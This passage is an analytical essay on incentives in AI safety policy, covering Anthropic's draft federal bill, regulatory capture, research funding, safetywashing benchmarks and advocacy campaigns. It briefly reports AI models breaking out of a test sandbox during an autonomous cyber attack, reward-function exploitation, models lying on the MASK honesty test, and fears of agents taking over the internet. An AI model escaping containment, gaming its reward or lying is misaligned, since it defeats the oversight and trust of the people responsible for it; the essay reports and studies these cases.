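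Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came directly from California law (thezvi reprints his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino is right about the source, but the California law, SB 53, uses the numbers to define the risks that a company must write about in its framework, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government can stop a model. It makes sense to require a safety plan only for very large disasters, but much less sense to make the government wait for one that large before it can ask a judge for help.

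The draft is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in June. His *Policy on the AI exponential*, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), compared AI regulation to aviation regulation and argued that the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". An aircraft manufacturer must show that a new design is safe before it carries passengers, whereas the draft would require the government to show that a model was about to cause a catastrophe.

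In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed independent evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, he feared that a group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. The draft law that became public a month later had no mechanism for slowing the industry down. Cimino said Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn such new ideas into law.

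Amodei's essay had a mixed reception. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right." ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down as the work of "negative forces".

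A coordinated slowdown would also raise a competition problem. When leading companies agree to release products more slowly, they may protect their positions and keep prices high, which is why such agreements are suspect under antitrust law. Anthropic told Politico that it wanted a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to coordinate a slowdown. If a public authority set the pace for every company at the frontier, customers would have less reason to fear a cartel, although the slowdown could still help whichever company was ahead when it began.

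### Rules too heavy for rivals, or too light for the leaders

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Amodei answered that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, that Anthropic had supported the exemption, and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

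Amodei's last point answers only half of the accusation. Anthropic loses a paying customer if regulation puts a start-up that builds on Claude out of business, but it might be glad to see a start-up that trains its own frontier model struggle, because that start-up is a potential rival. The exemption is the better answer because it covers both kinds of start-up.

Other critics accuse the companies of wanting rules that are too weak. In June 2025, Brennan, Kak and Myers West of the AI Now Institute warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that industry leaders might write a federal standard that required some disclosure and prevented states from demanding more. They compared this to a dispute over facial recognition. When activists demanded bans on police use, technology companies announced that they supported regulation, and Washington state eventually passed a Microsoft-backed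 law that prescribed optional audits instead of a ban.

Policy experts who study capture seem to worry more about weak rules than about moats. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* and found that they were mainly concerned about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. The experts named these channels of influence most often:

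| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over research and researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or control over what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status, or deference to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
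| Media capture | 7 |

These counts reflect what the experts noticed and don't measure how much each channel changed policy. Seventeen interviews are also too few for small differences to be meaningful. Still, circulating a draft bill fits the description of agenda-setting, because legislators may start negotiating from the company's text instead of writing their own. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic also increased its ordinary lobbying, spending more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

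Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) likewise warns that companies could capture safety regulation. That warning applies to weak rules as well as heavy ones, and critics who use the word "capture" should say which they mean. Sacks's complaint would support a lighter law or a wider exemption, while AI Now's would support a stricter law and more freedom for the states. Both complaints could apply to the same law if it burdened newcomers while requiring almost nothing new of the leading companies. But evidence that Anthropic's draft is too weak does not support Sacks's complaint.

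Most critics of the draft thought it was too weak. Thezvi's newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects their reactions. In it, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argues that the draft would protect the public less than existing law does. He objects that it appears to stop states from suspending dangerous models and then makes federal suspension extremely difficult. It would also require a judge to consider the harm to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model running.

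Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, pointed to Anthropic's own policy framework from June, which said Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Bores thought the federal draft fell short, so by Anthropic's standard it should not have overridden any state law. This criticism is the most damaging because it doesn't depend on guessing Anthropic's motives.

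Cimino accepted part of it and wrote that Anthropic would revise the draft to give states a larger role in areas such as evaluator standards and the ability to shut a model down. He also explained that some members of Congress would reject any bill that didn't limit regulation somewhere, so a bill without preemption might not pass. The draft would leave states free to protect children and whistleblowers and would preserve ordinary liability. It also has two advantages over SB 53: a court could halt a company's internal use of a model, and a company would have to report a model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems.

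The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, was introduced in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model by emergency order, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write new rules. He preferred Anthropic's provisions on auditors' access to information.

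Bullock also suggested a motive that has little to do with competitors. Emergency powers and flexible rules are the easiest provisions for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Anthropic had reason to worry. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. This worry explains the requirement to ask a judge better than a wish to keep out rivals does, since any rival could use the same protection. It does not explain why states should lose their powers too, or why the threshold for action should be so high.

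### Exemptions and opposition from other companies

The exemptions are strong evidence against the claim that these laws are designed to crush start-ups. SB 53 has one, Lehane wanted one for start-ups and small developers, and Anthropic's federal framework from June would cover only the largest companies. If OpenAI's requests to California became amendments to SB 53 with the same threshold, the smaller developers Kimura mentions would not have to pay for them.

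But the exemption could shrink if legislators lower the revenue threshold, or matter less if customers start to demand the same safeguards from every supplier. Growing companies will also reach the threshold eventually, although a company with $500 million in revenue can usually afford a monitoring team. Unlike SB 53, Anthropic's framework would cover a laboratory that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research before it has much revenue. That could slow a future competitor, but it is also sensible safety policy because a model can be dangerous before it makes money.

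Opposition from other large companies is harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI did not endorse SB 53, and the company had lobbied against it. TechNet and a regional business group opposed an earlier version of SB 813, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed AB 1405. Trade associations would be unlikely to oppose these bills if the bills favored the technology industry.

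That evidence counts against capture by the industry as a whole. It is much weaker evidence against an attempt by one company to burden the others, because companies naturally object when a rival tries to raise their costs. The likely size of the burden is more informative. Anthropic noted in its endorsement that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had already adopted similar practices, so SB 53 would have raised their costs only slightly, and Anthropic could hardly have expected a large advantage from it.

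By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on the two California bills and on the need for a federal law. The security failures of that summer had given both companies better reasons than regulatory capture to want regulation, and had made opposing it more embarrassing, though a suspicious observer might call their agreement a sign of capture. It would be more worrying if they both backed a federal law that stopped states from going further.

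How the draft bill treats auditors may be the best available test of Anthropic's stated wish for a level playing field. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock noted that the government would not license these evaluators, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. Anthropic may trust itself to choose a good evaluator, but if it fears careless rivals, it should not want them to choose their own so freely. Cimino said that Anthropic was considering ways to prevent "evaluator shopping". Strict licensing would make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic alike to cut corners.

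## Unsolved problems as a case for research funding

A safety researcher applying for a grant has to persuade the funder that something important is still unknown and that money would help find it out. Researchers therefore have a financial incentive to call AI safety unsolved, much as companies have one to praise their own safety practices. The way funders choose between problems strengthens this incentive for researchers.

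### Unsolved but solvable

Many philanthropic funders, especially those influenced by effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good), judge a problem by its importance, tractability, and neglectedness. Importance is how much good solving it would do, tractability is the chance that more work would help, and neglectedness is how little others are already doing about it.

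A funder can estimate the value of a grant by multiplying three numbers: the value of solving what remains unsolved, the share of it that each 1% increase in the field's spending would solve, and the percentage by which the grant would increase that spending. For example, a £1 million grant spent within a year would increase spending by 10% in a field that spends £10 million a year.

| How the applicant describes the problem | Value of what remains | Share solved per 1% of extra spending | Increase in spending | Value of the grant |
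|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved, solvable and neglected | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10 |
| Almost solved | 20 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Hopeless | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Unsolved and solvable, but the field already spends £1 billion | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The first description makes the grant look 50 times as valuable as the second and 1,000 times as valuable as the third. Funders seldom do this calculation literally, but applicants know without it that "nearly finished" and "impossible" are bad answers.

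A funder can look up roughly what a field spends, but tractability has to be forecast, and the person who knows most about it is often the applicant. If she persuades the funder that each 1% of extra spending would solve 0.2% of the problem instead of 0.1%, she doubles the grant's estimated value. A sensible funder will discount such forecasts because every applicant has an incentive to be optimistic.

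Success is also awkward for the researcher. The more of the problem she solves, the smaller the next grant she can justify, unless she finds a new problem.

### What sociologists found about claims of ignorance

The historian Robert Proctor parodied this kind of grant application in Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008), with scientists explaining that they know this and that but not yet some other thing, "so fund me please!" He added that each question scientists answer seems to raise two more, so they never run out of ignorance to work on.

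Stocking and Holstein's *Constructing and Reconstructing Scientific Ignorance* (1993) gives an earlier and more general account. It argues that scientists and non-scientists emphasize or downplay ignorance in ways that serve their own interests, and that this affects which findings people believe. Journalists then emphasize the claims that suit their own concerns. The article synthesizes work by historians, philosophers, sociologists, and media and legal scholars, so it supports the view that interests influence such claims but does not measure how often researchers exaggerate.

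Later work has mostly studied industry rather than scientists. *Manufacturing doubt*, for example, is a case study of a trade association that tried to confuse the public about university research that threatened its industry. According to Wehling (2021), in *Why Science Does Not Know*, research labeled "agnotology" has focused almost exclusively on strategic ignorance, and mainly on powerful companies that cast doubt on sound science. There is much less evidence about scientists who might overstate a gap in knowledge in order to study it.

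Wehling also describes a kinder view of the practice. In 1987 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about "specified ignorance", the recognition of what scientists don't yet know but need to know before they can learn more. Finding such a gap takes skill, so a researcher who writes a good list of open problems has already done some useful science. But the list is selective, and researchers may leave out a gap because they can't study it with their usual methods or because it promises little funding or prestige. An ethnographic study by June Jeon found that scientists often readily abandoned a topic when its funding ended, and justified this by saying that a mature scientist is open to new challenges.

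Governments also use ignorance this way. *In praise of ignorance* (Gaudet, 2012) coined the term "ignorance mobilization" for using ignorance to achieve a goal. Gaudet's example is PrioNet Canada, a research network that the Canadian government funded after mad cow disease had badly damaged the beef industry. She argues that because the government had little knowledge to apply, it was mobilizing ignorance for political and economic ends. The ignorance was real, and the beef industry's losses were a good reason to reduce it.

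### OpenAI's pledge and the call for a third

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote that nobody had a solution yet, but that early experiments looked promising and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. The case fits the first row of the table, except that the team's main funder was its own employer. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

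OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its 2023 computing power was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount over four years. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and 500 two years later, the 20 pledged units would have been only 4% of the later total.

Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never given it the promised share. OpenAI's public statements that the problem was urgent probably helped it recruit researchers, but outsiders could not check whether the team got the resources it was promised. OpenAI did fund some outside research, through a $10 million grant programme it set up with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

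Also in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

A fixed share has the advantage of growing automatically as companies spend more on making models capable. It also costs the companies a good deal, so they would hardly have proposed it themselves. But many of the co-authors were AI researchers, whose field would receive the money, and the one-third figure doesn't depend on how much useful safety work is ready to be done.

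A quota would also encourage companies to relabel existing work as safety research. A company that spends $100 million of its $3 billion research budget on safety would need another $900 million to reach a third. It could fund new safety research, or it could reclassify its existing work on making models follow instructions, which customers want anyway. The quota's effectiveness therefore depends on how it defines safety research.

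### What the funds ask for

No one has since created a fund on the scale Bengio and his co-authors wanted, but several smaller ones exist. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. At the launch, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment urgent and under-resourced, and said progress was too slow compared with AI development. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, with new money from OpenAI and Microsoft.

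The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It asked for new ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and to attack models in search of weaknesses. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, announced that it expected to spend about $40 million in five months on technical safety research, and listed 21 research areas for applicants. Both calls were for research, though philanthropists in this field also pay for campaigns.

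Each funder had decided which gaps mattered before anyone applied. This is a reasonable way to spend money, but it gives researchers who think a different gap is more important a reason to describe their work in the funder's terms. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the original backers of the British fund, so an academic with a government grant may be spending company money.

### Company money in universities

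Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined how common such funding is among 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They looked for financial ties to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. One measure counted only direct funding, meaning a grant or award to the professor. A broader measure also counted graduate funding and any past job with one of the companies, even an internship. The percentages below exclude faculty whose funding was unknown.

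| Group | Direct funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science faculty | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Faculty who work on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Faculty with at least one recent paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Many cases are unknown. If none of those professors had a tie, the figures for all faculty would fall to 29% and 47%. Faculty who wrote about ethics were also no more likely to have direct funding than AI faculty in general. That suggests companies were funding AI research broadly, and gives little support to the idea that they were courting potential critics.

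Casper and colleagues, who also criticized undisclosed company ties in the debate over evidence-based policy, cite this study as showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or received money from them. This overstates the study's findings. Abdalla and Abdalla warn that their figures don't generalize to all academics, because computing power and funding are concentrated at elite universities like the four they studied.

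The study also didn't compare the work of funded and unfunded researchers, so it measures exposure to company money, not its effect. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intention to influence academics. They argue for an effect mainly by analogy with tobacco companies. In 1986, the companies' Council for Tobacco Research stated that it had provided more than $130 million for independent research, resulting in nearly 2,600 papers, and that eminent scientists considered questions about smoking and health unresolved. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous and steered money towards the basic science of cancer.

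Much of that research was good, and the basic science of cancer really was unsolved. The tobacco companies benefited because the questions weren't about cigarettes. The AI Safety Fund, by contrast, pays researchers to look for dangers in the kind of product its sponsors sell. It would resemble the tobacco council more closely if it funded only research on distant hazards and turned down anyone who wanted to examine current models.

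### Safety scores that mostly track ability

Incentives may also affect what researchers count as safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests that give each model a score) measure anything distinct from general ability. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.
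2. They reduced these to a single ability score for each model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by ability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse order. They treated anything below 40% as low.

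In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Accurate answers about long texts, used in research on supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
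| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of demographic groups | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to users' tricks for getting harmful help | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. A company could therefore announce better safety scores by training a larger model, without doing any additional safety work. The researchers criticized Google DeepMind for reporting one such benchmark as a safety measure, although its designers had included it only for comparison with a test of bias.

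The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, can improve when a model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence is no better justified. The score adds the squared error in the model's confidence to a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, and a lower total is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its total is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another is right 90% of the time but always reports 99% confidence. Although it is overconfident, its total is about 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098, so it appears much better calibrated. When Ren and colleagues measured the error in confidence alone, the correlation with accuracy fell from 95.5% to 20.1%.

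A benchmark that tracks ability can still measure something valuable. A model that scores high on TruthfulQA may really repeat fewer falsehoods. But if larger models will fix a problem anyway, a grant to fix it belongs in the "almost solved" row, even if the applicant calls the problem unsolved. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with ability, which would give funders an easy way to check such claims.

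The sample probably makes some correlations look stronger than they would be among leading models. The models ranged from a tiny version of Qwen to Mixtral 8x22B, which was more than 200 times larger. Across that range, scores on almost any test that requires a model to understand the question will rise with ability. Among a few leading models of similar ability, scores on the same test might depend more on how carefully each company trained its model.

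Ren and colleagues blame safetywashing partly on researchers who present ordinary capability work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers, and partly on companies' public relations. Both explanations are plausible, but the team examined benchmarks, not grant applications. They also had interests of their own. Several worked at the Center for AI Safety, which does research on robustness and on removing hazardous knowledge from models, and those areas did fairly well in the analysis. Research on supervising very capable models, which competes for some of the same money, did badly. But so did the ETHICS benchmark, which team member Dan Hendrycks had helped create. The team also released their code, so a rival who suspects bias can rerun the analysis.

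MASK, a 2025 follow-up benchmark from largely the same group, compares what a model states under pressure to lie with what it states without that pressure, so a model cannot score well just by knowing more facts. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. This is a useful test of the idea that researchers can separate safety from ability, though it is not fully independent of the earlier work and does not replicate the original correlations.

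### Who gains from saying that the problem is solved

Company researchers often have the opposite incentive. Their employer wants to sell the model, and a researcher who shows that a safeguard works is easier to promote than one who shows that it doesn't. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations staff about research on certain topics. Such pressure could affect much of the published evidence, because companies do a lot of the research. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

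Companies may also want research to look productive so that regulators will not intervene. Yew and Judge discuss Rodrigo Ochigame's argument that technology companies promoted the field of "ethical AI" amid the scandals of 2018 to shift attention from strict rules to self-governance.

Governance researchers benefit most if technical solutions exist but companies neglect them. In that case, another laboratory grant would achieve little, while a study of audits or liability could have the high value shown in the first row of the table. Stelling and colleagues found that companies fall furthest short of their peers' best practice in governance. This finding serves governance researchers' interests, but anyone can check it by rescoring the public documents it is based on.

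### Checking whether a problem is unsolved

Researchers whose motives are questioned can reply that others can check whether many of these problems are unsolved. If a grantee claims that nobody can build a safeguard that resists jailbreaks, a company that disagrees can submit its own safeguard for testing, and anyone can try to break it, whatever their funding or views on AI risk. If independent attackers keep failing, the grantee's claim looks weak, even if she sincerely believes it.

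It is harder to show that a problem is unsolved for systems that don't exist yet. The Superalignment team wanted to control models much smarter than people, and nobody could test a method on one. Researchers could show that a method failed on current models and argue that it would fail on stronger ones, but that argument relies on judgement, so a funder should ask people with different interests to review it. Claims about tractability need the same review, since a problem being unsolved is no evidence that £1 million would help.

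Testing also can't show whether researchers have chosen the right problem. The Council for Tobacco Research could have proved that its questions about cancer were unsolved. To detect a funder's influence on which problems researchers study, someone has to look at the proposals the funder rejected and ask researchers which ones they never bothered to write.

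## Advocates argue from neglect and from ignorance

A researcher has to persuade one funder, but a campaign needs thousands of people to care about safety frameworks they will never read. In 1988 the sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford divided this work into three tasks: naming a problem and its cause, proposing a remedy, and giving people a reason to act. According to Ciurel's summary of their theory, the first task includes saying who is to blame.

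The adoption-gap claim makes it easy to blame a company, because the company promised something and didn't do it. The knowledge-gap claim makes it easier to argue for stopping, but nobody is at fault merely for not knowing something, so a campaign that uses this claim has to blame companies for going ahead anyway. Polletta and Chen (2011) report that clear, focused and coherent frames are more likely to win people over, which gives campaigners a reason to choose one claim even if they believe both.

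| Task | The Midas Project | Statement on Superintelligence | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and blame | Companies break their own safety rules, and nobody stops them | Companies are racing to build something nobody can control | AI may outrun human control, and competition keeps any one company from slowing down |
| Remedy | Independent checks, and rules that companies don't write themselves | Prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | An international effort to develop ways of slowing down |
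| Who should act | Regulators and legislators | Anyone, by signing and sharing | The US government |

### Publicizing broken promises

The Midas Project is a nonprofit watchdog that tracks whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. In September 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires, saying it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and give each risk a tier from one to three. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

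OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and put Astra in the highest category for cyberattacks, so the missing tier for cyberattacks may be little more than a labeling omission. The more serious allegation is that the older framework has no assessment of loss of control, and OpenAI's models had broken out of a test only two months earlier. No court has ruled on these allegations.

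Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Bad publicity probably worries the company more, and the accusation is simple enough to fit in a headline. OpenAI can't easily call the rule unreasonable, because it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", as Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune.

Broken voluntary promises help campaigners in the same way. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card (a report on what a model can do and how the company tested it). A critic told Fortune (2025) that such failures were "particularly disappointing" because the companies had promised to publish these reports.

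In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the Midas Project's evidence against four companies. The clearest case is against xAI, which said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

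The case against Google depends more on interpretation. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said the old evaluations still applied, then said Google had done additional ones. An increase of that size seems material, but outsiders cannot tell what the additional evaluations covered.

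Gallagher blames these failures on a system in which companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance, and says the people involved are not negligent. Blaming the system is fairer than blaming individuals, though less satisfying for the campaign.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had called for a pause in 2023, launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, a single sentence that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

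The first condition relies on the knowledge-gap claim, so a company could keep every promise it has made and still not meet it. The second condition requires public consent, so the prohibition would continue if researchers solved the technical problem but the public objected.

Signatories disagree about whether the Statement calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell's description is better if scientists could ever agree that superintelligence is safe, but the Statement doesn't specify how many must agree or who would decide. Critics of evidence-based AI policy worried that vague milestones would let governments postpone rules forever, and the same vagueness could make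 this prohibition permanent.

FLI also gives two definitions of what it wants to prohibit. Its press release defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The Statement's preamble, which thezvi reprints in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A prohibition based on the first definition would take effect earlier.

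This vagueness helps the campaign attract people who would disagree about the details. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute asked its newsletter readers to sign and share the Statement, and its website later showed more than 134,000 signatures. Signing takes a minute and has no downside for most people, so the total shows that the idea is popular but is weak evidence of how strongly people support it.

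FLI's president, Max Tegmark, overstated a poll's result when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll had found that 5% supported unregulated development, and the other 95% would include people who want companies to develop superintelligence under regulation. A better figure from the same poll is the 64% who thought nobody should develop it until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

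Politicians who took up the idea changed the condition for ending the halt. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress could create the agency at any time, and everyone would know when it had, but that would not show that anyone had learned to control superintelligence. The bill's condition is therefore much easier to meet, and any safety afterwards would depend on what the agency did.

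### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that companies were close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wanted the ability to hit the brakes if necessary, as The Decoder put it, but did not ask for a pause.

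The signatories wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of frontier AI progress, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They are claiming a gap in knowledge about how to slow AI down, whereas the Statement's first condition is about making AI safe.

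A company can already slow itself down, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But companies lack a way to make their rivals stop too and to check that they have. Parts of this are fairly well understood, since inspectors could use records of computing power to enforce a cap. An agreement between rival governments would be much harder to reach and verify, and better technical tools would not give either government a reason to sign.

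The statement is convenient for the signatories' employers because it blames competition and requires nothing of them in the meantime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could sign without slowing Anthropic's work. But the employees were also calling for the means to hold back the industry that pays them, and many probably own shares in it. Amodei went further in September and proposed that companies coordinate the pace of development.

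### Does enforcement undermine a halt?

Someone who wants a halt can object, with some basis, that the Midas Project makes the companies' promises sound adequate. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reprints a press release in which Johnston called the companies' Seoul commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and urged the companies to follow through. If they all did, legislators might conclude that the problem was fixed.

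Campaigners for accountability object instead to the claim that nobody knows how to control AI. A company whose model causes harm can use that claim to blame the state of the science when the company may have been careless.

Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* shows both reactions to the Hugging Face attack. David Krueger, founder of Evitable, an advocacy group that wants to end the AI race, was unimpressed by OpenAI's disclosure and said he would celebrate when the company stopped putting his life at risk. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control", which in her view obscured the difference between autonomy and a faulty reward function, the part of training that determines which behaviour a model learns to repeat. OpenAI had given its models the task,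 and few people understood the known limits of the sandbox meant to contain them.

In Khlaaf's account, OpenAI is responsible because it chose the task and the sandbox. But nobody can reliably write a reward function that a model won't satisfy in some unwanted way. OpenAI may have neglected a known precaution by using a weak sandbox, and it may also have needed the sandbox because this problem is unsolved.

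A rough calculation shows when the two campaigns would hinder each other. Suppose current practice leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, applying every known measure would reduce it to 6%, and a halt would reduce it to 1%. If campaigners ignore enforcement and have a 30% chance of winning a halt, the average risk is 5.9%. If they first win a law enforcing every known measure and still have a 30% chance of winning a halt, the average risk is 4.5%.

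The law might make the public complacent and reduce the chance of a halt. In this example, the law would still be worth having as long as that chance stayed above 2%. But a weaker law, which reduced the risk only to 7.5%, would be worth having only if the chance of a halt stayed above about 25%. So people who want a halt should worry most about laws that reassure the public but barely reduce the risk.

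Legislators who have passed such laws don't seem to have become complacent. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety published a joint statement through the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that companies were rushing to build highly capable systems "before solving problems of alignment and safety", and that coordinated efforts to slow down were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their statement is unusually credible because they had an obvious interest in saying that their own laws were enough. But most legislators have spent much less time on AI safety and might be easier to reassure.

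### Companies neglect measures that would not be enough

The combined position is that companies neglect useful measures and that those measures would not make advanced AI safe even if every company applied them. The two claims are consistent because a measure can be useful without being sufficient. A seat belt is useful in a car with faulty brakes, and the faulty brakes don't excuse a driver who refuses to wear one.

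OpenAI, for example, promised to assign each model a risk tier for loss of control and, if the Midas Project is right, did not do so. As with the test for biological weapons, a low tier would have proved little, but a high one would have been a useful warning, so OpenAI had good reason to do the assessment.

Many advocates already hold this view. Gallagher calls the companies' standards "largely inadequate" and warns that auditing compliance with a hollow standard will achieve little. She recommends a system like the one for financial accounts, in which an expert body under a federal regulator writes the rules that auditors apply. FLI also uses both claims. Nine months after the Statement, it graded companies on their safety practices and reported that they had weakened key commitments. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges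 even as capabilities grow* (2026).

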